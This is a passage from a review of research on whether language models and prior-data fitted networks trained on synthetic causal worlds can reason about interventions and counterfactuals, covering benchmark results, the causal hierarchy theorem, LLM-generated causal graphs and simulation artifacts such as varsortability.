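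### Learning a world from observations of it

In most experiments so far, the question states the causal model, but people more often learn how something works from many separate observations and need that knowledge later. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) imitated this by training language models further on observations of fictional events and then asking what caused what. The models could infer from times and places that one event had not caused another, but they learned little from counterfactual statements. They also relied on the position of the events in the text. Even after the researchers reduced this reliance, the models tended to assume that an earlier event had caused a later one. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues found that models reading stories took similar shortcuts, inferring causes from the order of events or from what they already knew about the subject,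 but that simply reformulating the task helped.

*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, presented at ICLR in 2026, reports a more systematic test. The researchers generated a world with a known graph and true-or-false variables, turned cases from it into text, and fine-tuned language models on the text. They then tested the models on simple prediction, association and intervention. Because they controlled the training text, they could vary its mixture and see which abilities changed.

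The models learned individual mechanisms and handled a shift in the distribution of cases, as long as training had included some examples from the new distribution. They did poorly at joining mechanisms into chains they had not seen, handling new scenario structures, and applying what they had learned in one task to a related one. For example, a model might learn from some texts that a power cut stops a pump, and from others that a stopped pump floods a cellar, yet fail to predict that a power cut floods the cellar. The researchers conclude that the models stored local causal information without forming an accurate model of the whole world.

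This is the most direct support for the sceptical view, since it shows real but piecemeal learning. However, it does not include counterfactuals, and it tests memory and reasoning together. A model that cannot combine two facts from separate training texts may combine them easily when both are in the prompt.

Models also have trouble combining a new premise with facts learned in training. *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* (2025) tested GPT-4o on counterfactual questions that required this. The model sometimes ignored the premise and sometimes relied on it too heavily. Simple fine-tuning improved its counterfactual answers only slightly and could make its factual answers worse.

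### Training on one level of the ladder and testing on another

Lu and colleagues tested whether training on one kind of causal question helps models answer another. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 8,000 questions from a single level of the causal ladder, then tested them on every level with new worlds. The RLVR models wrote out their reasoning before answering, while the SFT models learned to answer immediately.

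The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two larger models. It covers only questions in which the observation and the intervention make a measurable difference. Ranges give the results of training on each of the other two levels.

| Tested on | Size | Untrained, with reasoning | RLVR, same level | RLVR, other levels | SFT, same level | SFT, other levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
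| Intervention | 7B | 51.0 | 90.4 | 86.3–87.5 | 58.2 | 60.1–60.7 |
| Intervention | 32B | 89.4 | 97.4 | 96.4–97.5 | 69.8 | 68.4–70.2 |
| Association | 7B | 18.6 | 57.4 | 39.7–40.9 | 40.4 | 24.0–34.7 |
| Association | 32B | 58.7 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 48.0 | 39.6–46.0 |
| Counterfactual | 7B | 7.3 | 13.6 | 12.5–14.7 | 15.3 | 6.3–9.6 |
| Counterfactual | 32B | 11.0 | 16.4 | 16.6–18.1 | 18.1 | 11.4–13.6 |

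At these sizes, RLVR beat SFT whenever the test level differed from the training level. The 32B model did as well on intervention questions after training on association questions as it did after training on intervention questions. This counts against the sceptics, because the models had learned something that the levels share. After RLVR, they more often summed out one or two variables at a time instead of writing a single large sum, and they made fewer mistakes in probability. The comparison with SFT is rather unfair, though. On association and intervention questions, the 32B model did worse after SFT than it had before fine-tuning when allowed to reason step by step, so some of RLVR's lead comes from writing out the steps.

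The 3B model behaved much more as the sceptics would predict. When trained and tested on the same level, it did worse with RLVR than with SFT, scoring 50.0% against 56.4% on interventions and 26.3% against 36.0% on associations. Even the 50.0% overstates the model's ability, because in about half of the intervention questions at most two variables matter, and the answer is either the value that somebody set or a probability printed in the question. RLVR taught the model which number to copy in these questions, raising its score from 24% to 90%, but its score on the rest, which need a calculation, went from 8% to 7%.

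Lu and colleagues attribute this to how capable the model was before training, because RLVR needs some successes to build on. The 3B model at first tried to sum over the other variables but rarely got the sums right, and after training it mostly stopped calculating and stated an answer. The 7B and 32B models succeeded often enough for training to reinforce the calculation.

However, starting accuracy alone does not predict the outcome. The untrained 7B model answered 18.6% of association questions correctly, hardly more than the 3B model's 16.5% on interventions, yet it learned to solve many of the harder ones through RLVR. Whether the early rewards go to sound calculations or to shortcuts also seems to matter.

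When models were trained and tested on counterfactuals, RLVR scored below SFT at all three sizes. This comparison covers only the 712 of 8,000 test questions that met the table's condition, and for the two larger models the difference was 12 questions, which could easily be chance. On all 8,000, RLVR led by about 15 points at 7B and 14 at 32B, but a model can get many of those questions right while ignoring part of the question.

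The low scores matter more than which method scored best. The 32B model answered 18.1% of counterfactual questions correctly after RLVR on association questions and 16.4% after RLVR on counterfactuals, so practice on counterfactuals brought no particular benefit. In the solutions they read, Lu and colleagues found no attempt to build a twin network or infer the hidden noise, either before or after training. Explaining the twin network in the prompt did not help. RLVR cannot reward a step that no attempt contains, so the models got better at the surrounding arithmetic but never learned abduction. In the programs of Vashishtha and colleagues, abduction means finding one small whole number. Models sometimes manage this without training, and RLVR did improve it.

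### Taking away the familiar words

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) measured how much models depend on meaningful variable names. They replaced the names in existing questions with placeholders, so that "smoking" might become X₁ and "cancer" X₂, and kept the numbers and correct answers the same. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The table gives average accuracy in percent before and after the change. The averages for CRASS and e-CARE exclude one small model that gave the same answer to every question.

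| Benchmark | Models up to 14B | Models of 70B and above |
|---|---|---|
| CLadder, intervention questions | 61.8 → 54.2 (down 7.6) | 64.2 → 57.5 (down 6.7) |
| CRASS, everyday counterfactuals | 74.8 → 47.8 (down 27.0) | 91.6 → 62.0 (down 29.6) |
| e-CARE, everyday causes and effects | 68.3 → 57.2 (down 11.1) | 81.1 → 63.0 (down 18.1) |

The largest drops in performance, on CRASS and e-CARE, are the least informative. Questions in these datasets do not state a causal model, and the researchers replaced every noun in them. Suppose a glass falls on a stone floor, and the question is what would have happened if it had landed on a pillow. With the nouns replaced, an X₁ falls on an X₂, and the question is what would have happened if it had landed on an X₃. Causal skill cannot answer that, so the lower performance shows only that the nouns carried information the answer needed.

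CLadder is the better test because its questions supply the probabilities. Accuracy there fell most on subjects about which models are likely to have learned strong associations, such as vaccines (21.3 points) and smoking (12.1). This fits the idea that the models were partly basing their answers on training text about vaccines instead of on the probabilities given. But that idea does not explain why accuracy rose by 8.8 points for stories about water.

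Some of the drop may come from clumsy word replacement. One printed question gives the probability of an alarm ringing "for people who drink coffee" and asks whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. The altered version keeps "drink" in the facts but asks about "X₂ coffee", so the reader has to guess what X₂ means. Yu and Zhou acknowledge the bad grammar but doubt that it explains the pattern.

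CLadder also has questions whose variables are already invented words. On these, the placeholders changed accuracy by only 0.04 points on average. Invented words carry no associations from training, so replacing them removes no useful information. This supports Yu and Zhou's explanation, but the models were also close to chance on these questions to begin with, so their accuracy could not fall much. Two of the five models gave the same answer to at least 92% of them. The researchers also point out that association questions showed no drop, but accuracy on those yes-or-no questions was only 50.8% before the change.

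Reasoning at length before answering seems to help. DeepSeek-R1, which does this, lost 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE, less than the average large model on each, though about a fifth of its responses contained no usable answer. With five solved examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-14B scored 72.2% on the placeholder questions, compared with 64.0% on the original questions without examples.

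### Separating knowledge from reasoning

In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) removed familiar names more cleanly. They took 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote two matching sets of documents about them. One set uses the real names, and the other replaces them with invented names of the same type, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. Related names stay linked, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Both sets require the same reasoning, but a model can use what it remembers only in the set with real names.

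The researchers asked six models questions that combine several facts, such as who a certain actor's city of birth was named after. From memory alone, the models scored about 20 out of 100 with real names and almost 0 with invented ones. When the models received all the necessary documents, along with some irrelevant ones, they did as well with invented names as with real ones, and sometimes better, apparently because they had no remembered facts to distract them from the text.

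The difference remained when models had to find the information themselves. A search system that used a language model found fewer of the relevant documents in the renamed world. In another task, models had to get from one page to another by following links, and real names gave them an advantage of 20 to 30 points. Letting them read the pages as well as the links reduced this advantage by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

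These tasks are not causal, so they are only indirect evidence about the sceptical view. They suggest that current models can combine stated facts about unfamiliar things, and that they depend on familiarity mainly when deciding where to look for relevant facts. This fits the transfer results for UniCo and similar training, which were strongest when the question supplied the causal model. An open question doesn't come with the relevant facts already selected, so the model has to find them itself.

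### Whether newer models and better training remove the failures

Defenders of synthetic training reply that most of these failures come from small models, narrow data or imitation. They have a good case for the failures caused by rewording. Chen and colleagues included worlds with meaningful variable names but random causal links, so that familiar words would stop predicting the answer. After RLVR, Chen's model held up well under rewording, and Astorga and colleagues found gains that carried over from code to prose. A modern model with varied training is therefore unlikely to fail as completely as the fine-tuned models did on Corr2Cause.

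Increasing model size is a less reliable remedy. It helped greatly in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but the drop on CLadder was nearly the same for models above 70 billion parameters as for models below 15 billion. Yu and Zhou tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and none that had been fine-tuned for causal reasoning, so their results are weak evidence of what the best systems of late 2026 can do when they have time to reason.

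In January 2026, Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli, in *Stress-Testing Reasoning with Causal World Models*, gave leading models puzzles in which a hidden causal program turns one grid of cells into another. The models had to predict the grid that would have resulted from a changed input, write the program, or identify the logical rules connecting the cells. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly perfect on the logical rules, which contradicts any general claim that language models cannot work out mechanisms in an unfamiliar world. However, that part used only three tasks with ten prompts each. Scores varied widely across the whole test, and no model was best at everything. Some models predicted grids well but wrote programs poorly, and others did the reverse, although both tasks depend on understanding the same kind of mechanism.

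Maasch and colleagues also varied the examples in the prompt. Including counterfactual examples gave equal or better accuracy on counterfactual puzzles for 11 of 17 models. The same examples rarely helped with the other tasks, improving logical reasoning in 2 of 15 models and program writing in 2 of 13. This is the narrow kind of benefit that the sceptics expect, although putting examples in a prompt is not the same as training on them.

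Leading models still have trouble when a question leaves out the structure of the world. In May 2026, Batzoglou found that these models could recover part of the mechanisms behind a table of experiments. Their scores fell sharply when the question did not give the causal order of the variables or identify those with no causes, and more experiments did not make up for the missing information. GPT-5.5 also left many counterfactual and intervention questions unanswered or wrong in Astorga and colleagues' worlds, even when every mechanism was stated. Several newer models have come out since these tests. The failures on fully stated worlds seem the most likely to disappear, because avoiding them is largely a matter of careful calculation. Models have made much less progress at working out an unfamiliar structure themselves, which they would need to do to answer the pneumonia family's question.

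## The view that missing assumptions, not missing skill, are the obstacle

Future models may well become more skilled at working out unfamiliar causal structures. The fourth view is that this will not help with many real questions, because the evidence does not determine the structure. Several causal models can fit every available observation and still imply different answers, and reasoning from the data alone cannot show which model is right. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, make the general point that causal conclusions need assumptions beyond those of a purely statistical analysis.

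People who hold this view can accept that synthetic worlds teach abduction, action and prediction. They object that the builder of a synthetic world supplies the assumptions, while nobody supplies them for a family asking what would have happened with the other antibiotic.

### Two worlds with the same data

Let T be 1 if a patient takes a drug, let Y be 1 if the patient recovers, and let U stand for everything hidden about the patient. T and U are each set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip. In world A, Y = U, so the drug does nothing. In world B, Y is 1 exactly when T and U differ, so the drug cures patients with U = 0 and prevents the recovery of patients with U = 1.

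| T | U | Y in world A | Y in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row has a probability of one quarter, so someone who sees only T and Y finds all four combinations equally often in both worlds. An experiment does not distinguish the worlds either. In both worlds, half of people recover if everyone has to take the drug, and half recover if nobody takes it.

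A patient who took the drug and recovered must have U = 1 in world A, and so would have recovered without the drug. In world B, the same patient must have U = 0 and would not have recovered without it. These answers are opposite, even though both come from carrying out abduction, action and prediction without error.

There are also worlds in between. Suppose a third hidden coin makes each patient follow B's rule with probability q and A's rule otherwise. The data would look the same as before, but the chance that our patient would have recovered anyway would be 1 − q, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

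Bareinboim and colleagues use a similar pair of worlds, with a patient who took the treatment and died. They add a third world to show that records without experiments leave even more undecided. In it, the records show no link between treatment and recovery, but treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%. The quarter of patients whom the treatment would save never take it by choice.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

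Bareinboim and colleagues prove that cases like the coins are typical. In their terms, a higher level of the causal ladder collapses to a lower one for a given SCM if every SCM that matches the given one on the lower level also matches it on the higher level. If counterfactuals collapsed to interventions, enough experiments would settle every counterfactual. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that the SCMs for which any level collapses form a set of measure zero.

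"Almost never" here means that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one that collapses. Similarly, a dart thrown at random at a square has zero probability of landing exactly on a line drawn across it, because the line has no area even though it contains infinitely many points.

Such SCMs do exist. If X is a fair coin and Y always equals X, an experiment shows that Y follows X in every case, which settles all the counterfactuals. But if Y has even a little noise, the experiment can only confine some counterfactuals to a narrow range.

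The proof shows how to alter a typical SCM without changing the answer to any question about association or intervention. In the hypertension example from the first section, Bareinboim and colleagues change the hidden circumstances of 1% of the patients. No observation or experiment on the three recorded variables could reveal the change, but it raises the share of patients who would survive both with and without hypertension by half a percentage point.

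The theorem guarantees only that some higher-level questions remain undetermined, and the data may still narrow down their answers a great deal. Suppose 90% of patients in a large trial recover with a drug and 10% recover without it. Then 10% of all patients would fail to recover with the drug and 90% would fail to recover without it, so at least 80% would recover only with it. The probability that an untreated patient who did not recover would have recovered with the drug is therefore between 89% (80/90) and 100%. For the coins, the same reasoning gives a range from 0% to 100%.

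Bareinboim and colleagues also stress that the theorem does not make causal inference impossible. Much of the field looks for assumptions that are weak enough to believe and strong enough to answer a question. Shpitser and Pearl's *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (2008), for instance, works out which questions can be answered when the causal graph is known. It too describes each level of the hierarchy as needing more detailed information than the one below.

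### What a trained network answers

A prior-data fitted network gives an answer even when the data do not determine one. Suppose 80% of the training worlds that could have produced the coin data are of type A and 20% are of type B. Each row of data has a probability of ¼ in both worlds, so n rows have a probability of (¼)ⁿ in both. By Bayes' rule, the weight of type A after n rows is

0.8 × (¼)ⁿ / [0.8 × (¼)ⁿ + 0.2 × (¼)ⁿ] = 0.8

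The data cancel out of the calculation, so an ideal network that is asked whether the patient would have recovered without the drug answers "yes" with probability 0.8, whether it has seen ten rows or ten million. The 0.8 comes from the mixture built into the generator, not from the patients. If the builder changed the mixture to half and half, the answer would become 0.5, although nobody had learned anything new about the drug.

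The same problem affects ρ, the correlation between a unit's two possible outcomes. The outcomes with and without the drug are always equal in world A, so ρ is 1, and always opposite in world B, so ρ is −1. The jointly trained networks of Danisman and colleagues take ρ from their training worlds, where it is usually positive, so they would probably favor world A.

Danisman and colleagues acknowledge that causal PFNs do not yet solve causal inference, and that two equally capable networks can favor different models that fit the same data. Language models trained on synthetic questions have the same problem, because their answers to questions like the one about the bishop depend on the noise convention used to generate their training questions.

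### Assumptions from the prior and from the user

Defenders of these networks can reply that every method needs assumptions, and that a prior at least makes them explicit. Robertson and colleagues present their prior as an extension of the usual practice, in which an analyst chooses one causal graph and reasons from it. Choosing one graph amounts to giving it a weight of 100%, so spreading the weight over many graphs is more cautious.

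This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the older methods avoid the problem. But a prior is open only in that people can read its code. A doctor can dispute the claim that nothing unrecorded influenced both the prescription and the recovery, but would find it much harder to dispute a rule for drawing random weights. Even the people who built the prior may not know what that rule implies. Melnychuk and colleagues had to simulate hundreds of datasets to discover that widely used priors contain very little confounding. Robertson and colleagues themselves warn that Do-PFN depends critically on how well its prior captures real causal complexity.

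Letting users add what they know is a better reply, because it supplies information that neither the table nor the generator contains. In Reuter and colleagues' two-variable example, adding the direction of causation was enough for the network to predict the effect of an intervention.

Knowing the direction of the causal arrows is often not enough to answer a counterfactual question. If we know that the drug affects some patients, we can rule out world A, but not world B or any of the mixtures. Suppose instead that pharmacologists are sure the drug never prevents a recovery. Since equal numbers recover with and without it, it cannot be causing any recoveries either. That leaves only world A, so the patient would have recovered anyway. No amount of data could establish this without the pharmacologists' claim, and the answer is only as reliable as that claim.

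### Networks that report when an effect is not identifiable

A network could also learn to recognize when the data do not determine the answer. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (Javurek, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that returns a range instead of a single estimate. The user enters a table, a patient's characteristics, a treatment and a number Γ, which limits how strongly a hidden common cause may influence who gets treated. The network estimates the lowest and highest average outcomes compatible with both the table and Γ.

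Training such a network is harder than training Do-PFN, because running a simulated world gives its true effect but not the range. Javurek and colleagues therefore search each world separately for the hidden causes that push the outcome as low or as high as possible, with a penalty for exceeding the permitted strength. They chose not to predict a probability for each value inside the range because, they write, these probabilities would be "purely driven by the prior construction".

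This method handles the 80% problem correctly because it gives a range instead of a single figure. Older methods compute the same kind of range but have to start again for every patient and every Γ. The network is faster, which makes it practical to check how a conclusion changes as the assumption weakens. The user still has to choose Γ, and cannot determine the right value from any table of data. The method also covers only questions about interventions. In the coin example, a similar method for counterfactuals would correctly return a range from 0 to 1, which would not help the patient.

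In *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals*, Talupula and Sharma (2026) train a network for factory sensor data to estimate an effect, the probability that the true effect is zero, and the probability that the effect is identifiable. The labeled training worlds include some with no effect and some in which a hidden cause creates a misleading correlation. The system separated zero effects from nonzero ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 where 0.5 is chance. Talupula and Sharma call these outputs learned heuristics, not formal guarantees. They also ran the system on 1,275 variables from a paper mill, but nobody knows the true causal graph there, so that run does not test these probabilities.

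Identifiability also depends partly on the assumptions, so a network cannot determine it from the table alone, even in principle. The same table can come from a world with a hidden common cause or from one without. Given only the table, a network can at best report how often the effect was identifiable in the training worlds that produced similar tables. Its warning then depends on the prior, as its estimate does. Javurek's approach avoids this by making the assumption an input.

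### Causal graphs from language models

The remaining reply is that a language model may already have learned the causal structure from its training text. This is the most promising reply, because besides tables of data, text contains experimental results, descriptions of mechanisms and expert judgments, which are the kind of knowledge the theorem requires. Accurate recitation of causal facts is enough for this purpose, although *Causal Parrots* treated such recitation as a weakness. According to *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026), language models do much better than chance when asked whether one thing causes another, and researchers can combine these answers into a whole graph.

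However, many of the best results come from graphs that the models have probably memorized. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as GPT-4 by giving them the name of a standard graph and a list of its variables, and asking for the arrows. The models reproduced three small graphs without a mistake, including ASIA, the lung-disease network that CauSim also used. They could have inferred the arrows from general knowledge, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. But they could also list most of ASIA's variables from its name alone, which suggests memorization because it is hard to do by reasoning.

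The researchers then collected four graphs that experts had published after the models' training data ended. On one about Alzheimer's disease, with 11 variables and 19 arrows, a language model had an F1 score of 0.54 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.93 on ASIA. Combining the model's graph with a statistical method that uses data raised the score to 0.67. Some of the shortfall may be reasonable disagreement, because the five specialists behind the experts' graph disagreed substantially, and it contains the arrows that at least two of them drew.

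Not every study finds signs of memorization. *DMCD* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to draft a graph from descriptions of the variables, then checks the graph against data. When asked to complete distinctive sentences from the papers behind the benchmarks, the model could not identify the right papers. This is limited evidence, because a model can know a graph without remembering the sentences around it, but the other tests also found no memorization.

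In the largest test, published in August 2026 as *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues put about 2.5 million questions of the form "does A directly cause B?" to 12 open-weight models. The questions covered every pair of variables in six published graphs. The table shows the average results for the five larger models, which have 31 to 72 billion parameters.

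| Graph | Proposed arrows that were correct | True arrows that the models found |
|---|---|---|
| A version of ASIA | 60.8% | 83.0% |
| COVID | 41.2% | 54.5% |
| River Status | 21.6% | 59.7% |
| Hepar2, a medical network | 8.6% | 59.3% |
| Coal Gasifier | 6.9% | 50.5% |
| Munin1 | 1.8% | 48.0% |

The models found about half or more of the true arrows but added many false ones. The low figures in the middle column partly reflect the size of the graphs. Munin1 has 186 variables and 34,410 ordered pairs, nearly all without an arrow, so even a small rate of false alarms would produce more false arrows than true ones. The 12 models raised false alarms often. They called 40.0% of indirect causes direct, accepted 36.0% of reversed arrows, and accepted an arrow for 28.2% of the other pairs that had none. In more than 80% of their mistakes about indirect causes and reversed arrows, the models stated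 a confidence of at least 80%. Only the version of ASIA showed signs of memorization, and it also had the best scores.

Models do better when they can assume that a link exists. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), a language model gave the correct direction of a link 93.3% of the time but correctly judged whether a link existed only 66.4% of the time. This suggests using data to find which variables are related and the language model to help determine the direction of each link. Kumar and colleagues similarly recommend treating a model's answers as "soft" suggestions that need outside checking.

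Stronger models make fewer mistakes, at least in familiar domains. *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (Patel, Patel and colleagues, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect, while weaker models proposed too many links. Some, for example, drew an arrow directly from smoking to breathlessness, although the disease variables between them explain the connection. But the test used only one graph, ASIA, so the result is little evidence of how models would do in a domain whose graph they have not seen. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

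A model's general knowledge can also take the place of evidence about the case at hand. *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media* (2026) gave models hundreds of posts that contained no useful information about two hurricanes and asked for causal graphs of the disasters. GPT-5.5 still produced plausible graphs, with F1 scores of 0.58 and 0.41. Grok 4.3 declined to draw one for the second hurricane. GPT-5.5's graphs reflect useful knowledge of how hurricanes usually unfold, but a counterfactual is about one particular hurricane. A reader could not tell from such a graph that the posts had contributed nothing.

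Even a language model with perfect recall of the medical literature could supply the missing assumption only if somebody had worked out the mechanism and written it down. That literature consists largely of trials and patient records, and in the coin example neither could distinguish the two worlds. The model could not determine ρ even from a thousand such trials.

### Why a wrong arrow survives good reasoning

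A simple example shows how a single mistake in the graph can affect the answer. Suppose a hospital table records whether each of 800 patients received a new or an old antibiotic, and whether they had a high fever.

| | Recovered on the new drug | Recovered on the old drug |
|---|---|---|
| No high fever | 90 of 100 (90%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| High fever | 150 of 300 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All patients | 240 of 400 (60%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |

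If the fever came first and doctors gave the new drug mostly to sicker patients, the right comparison is within each row, and the new drug raises recovery by 10 points. If the new drug causes fevers, the right comparison is between the totals, and it lowers recovery by 10 points. These answers assume that nothing else influenced both the choice of drug and the outcome. The two causal graphs differ only in the direction of the arrow between drug and fever, so a language model that reverses this arrow will recommend the worse drug even if the rest of its reasoning is correct.

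The later steps of the procedure don't correct the mistake. Abduction uses the wrong equations to infer the patient's hidden circumstances, and it will usually find some that fit, because the noise terms can compensate for the equations' errors. The action and prediction steps then apply those circumstances to the altered case.

Experiments with known answers show how much harm such mistakes do. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), a language model first writes a graph from stated facts about which variables are independent, then answers a question. It was correct 97.2% of the time when its graph was right, 93.9% when the graph was consistent but wrong, and 91.1% when the graph was inconsistent. The loss is fairly small, probably because many questions do not depend on the faulty part of the graph. Reversing a single arrow did more harm in Xu and Fu's experiment.

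Researchers have tried several ways of catching bad graphs when the correct graph is unknown. One is to check whether a model's causal statements could all be true together. In *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (2026), the number of contradictions rose with the number of errors the researchers planted. But some language models got good scores by claiming that nearly everything causes everything else, which is hard to contradict and not very informative.

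Another way is to have people check the graph, as *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) does for hospital cases. A language model builds each graph in five steps, and reviewers see it alongside the model's reasoning and the patient's timeline. The researchers found that drawing the graph took substantial engineering and was harder than deciding which patients to include.

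Expert review may work least well for counterfactuals. In *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, six specialists rated a model's answers about HIV treatment. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.54 for questions about association, 0.46 for interventions and 0.33 for counterfactuals. With so few raters, the decline could be partly due to chance, but it is also consistent with the experts filling in different assumptions.

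### Questions whose mechanism is known

The theorem is no obstacle to answering some real counterfactual questions, because people already know the mechanism and don't need to recover it from data. Bareinboim and colleagues mention that in Newtonian physics and molecular biology, scientists can sometimes write down the equations themselves and simulate the altered case to get the answer. An engineer can work out whether a beam would have held half the load. A programmer can rerun a program with one input changed, and an accountant can compute what someone's tax bill would have been if they had sold their shares a year later.

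These are also the questions for which training on synthetic worlds should help most. Someone still has to turn the known rules into a model, and a small language model succeeded at this in only about half of its attempts with the stroke scale. After that, the work is abduction and calculation. Some circumstances may stay hidden, such as a crack inside the beam, but physics limits how a crack could affect the beam under either load.

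The family's question about the other antibiotic falls somewhere in between. If laboratory tests show that the bacterium resists the first drug and that the second one kills it, pharmacology rules out many of the models in which the second drug would have failed, but it does not determine whether this patient's lungs and immune system would have recovered in time. Economists have no agreed equations for working out whether a different interest rate would have prevented a recession, and they disagree even about which variables belong in the model.

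## Whether constructed worlds resemble real ones closely enough

A network trained on constructed worlds can get an answer wrong even when the data and stated assumptions determine it, because the network learned to interpret data from tables that a program generated. Supporters of broad generators cite TabPFN, which trained only on synthetic tables and predicts well on real ones. They expect a sufficiently varied generator to cover the features of real data, much as robot engineers vary the friction and lighting in a simulator. Critics reply that a generator can draw millions of different graphs and weights and still leave the same unintended pattern in nearly every table, and that real data may lack this pattern.

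### A clue to the causal order

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that variance tends to grow along the causal order in the simulated data researchers use to test causal discovery algorithms, which try to recover a causal graph from a table. Each simulated variable is usually a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise, so an effect takes on variance from its causes and adds some of its own.

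One of their examples has three variables:

- A is pure noise with a variance of 4;
- B = A + noise with a variance of 3;
- C = (A + B)/√2 + noise with a variance of 1.

The variance of B is 4 + 3 = 7. A + B is twice A plus the noise in B, so its variance is 4 × 4 + 3 = 19, and the variance of C is 19/2 + 1 = 10.5. Someone who knew nothing about the equations could sort the variables by variance (4, 7, 10.5) and get the right causal order. Regressing each variable on the ones before it would then recover the arrows.

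Varsortability measures how well this trick works. It is the share of directed paths that end at a variable with a higher variance than the one they start from, with ties counting as half. The example has four paths (A→B, B→C, A→C and A→B→C), and variance rises along all of them, so its varsortability is 1. A value of 0.5 means sorting by variance is no better than guessing.

The trick depends on the units of measurement. If somebody records C in units twice as large, every value of C halves and its variance falls to about 2.6. Sorting now gives the order C, A, B, and varsortability drops to 0.25, although the causal relationships haven't changed. Standardizing, or dividing each variable by its standard deviation, gives every variable a variance of 1 and removes the clue.

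Reisach and colleagues drew positive and negative weights with absolute values between 0.5 and 2, as many earlier studies had. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their linear worlds and above 0.71 in common nonlinear ones. A simple baseline that sorted variables by variance and then ran regressions did about as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent algorithms that had seemed remarkably good at recovering graphs. On standardized data, both algorithms failed to recover the graph.

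In real data, effects need not vary more than their causes. A darts player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target, but the player's distance may well vary more than the miss does, even with both in centimeters. Reisach and colleagues measured varsortability, the degree to which variance increases from cause to effect, on real measurements of signaling proteins in cells, for which there is a consensus causal graph. They found a value of 0.57, close to chance.

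Standardizing solves only part of the problem. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (Reisach, Tami and colleagues, 2023) examines R², the share of a variable's variance that a regression on all the other variables can explain. In common simulations, R² also tends to rise along the causal order, because each variable's own noise makes up a shrinking share of its total variance. In the three-variable example, R² is 0.77 for A, 0.83 for B and 0.90 for C, and changing the units does not affect these figures.

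The researchers tested a method that sorts variables by R² on 1,000 simulated worlds, each with 20 standardized variables. In worlds where R² followed the causal order closely, the method matched or beat two established algorithms, PC and FGES. On the protein data, the equivalent of varsortability for R² was 0.82, but no method did well. Of the 110 ordered pairs of proteins, a graph with no arrows gives the wrong answer about interventions for 53. PC, the best method, was wrong for about 44 on average, and sorting by R² was wrong for about 48.

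These experiments tested algorithms that draw graphs, not prior-data fitted networks, but such networks may be even more exposed to the problem because their training rewards using any clue that works in the prior. If high variance usually marks a variable late in the causal order in the training worlds, the ideal network will use variance as evidence of order, and training on more worlds from the same generator will only strengthen that reliance. The figure of 0.82 partly supports the broad generators, since it suggests that some real systems share the R² pattern, and a network would be right to rely on the pattern in those systems. One dataset can't show how common the pattern is, and Reisach and colleagues call this an open question.

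### Real people with invented outcomes

One way to make test data more realistic is to keep the covariates of real people from a study and simulate only their outcomes. In such a semi-synthetic benchmark, the true effect of treatment is known because the outcomes are simulated.

IHDP, the most popular of these benchmarks, uses 25 characteristics of 747 premature infants with low birth weight. The original study was a randomized experiment on specialist child care. To imitate ordinary records, the benchmark's creator removed the treated children of nonwhite mothers, leaving 139 treated and 608 untreated children who differ systematically. Two formulas then supply each child's expected outcomes:

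- without treatment, exp((x + a)β);
- with treatment, xβ − ω.

Here x stands for the child's characteristics, a is a fixed shift, β is a list of randomly drawn weights, and ω is a constant that makes the average effect on the treated children equal to 4. Each draw of β gives a new version of the benchmark.

In *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (2021), Curth, Svensson and colleagues asked why a neural network called TARNet had a typical error of only 0.88 on IHDP while causal forests, a method economists use in real studies, had an error of 3.8. Much of the gap comes from the formulas used to generate the outcomes. TARNet estimates the outcomes with and without treatment and subtracts one from the other. Causal forests estimate the difference directly, which works best when the difference is simpler than the outcomes themselves. In IHDP, one outcome is exponential and the other is linear,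 so their difference is at least as complicated as either. When Curth and colleagues kept the children's characteristics but changed the formulas so that treatment added a simple amount to the untreated outcome, the ranking of methods changed considerably.

They also found that the standard deviation of the treatment effect ranged from 0.04 to 51.51 across 100 versions of IHDP. A plain average of the errors therefore depends mostly on a few extreme versions, in which the intervention greatly harms some children, even though it raised test scores in the real study. The errors of 0.82 for CausalPFN and 6.07 for Do-PFN given earlier are also averages over many versions, so part of the gap between them may come from a few implausible ones.

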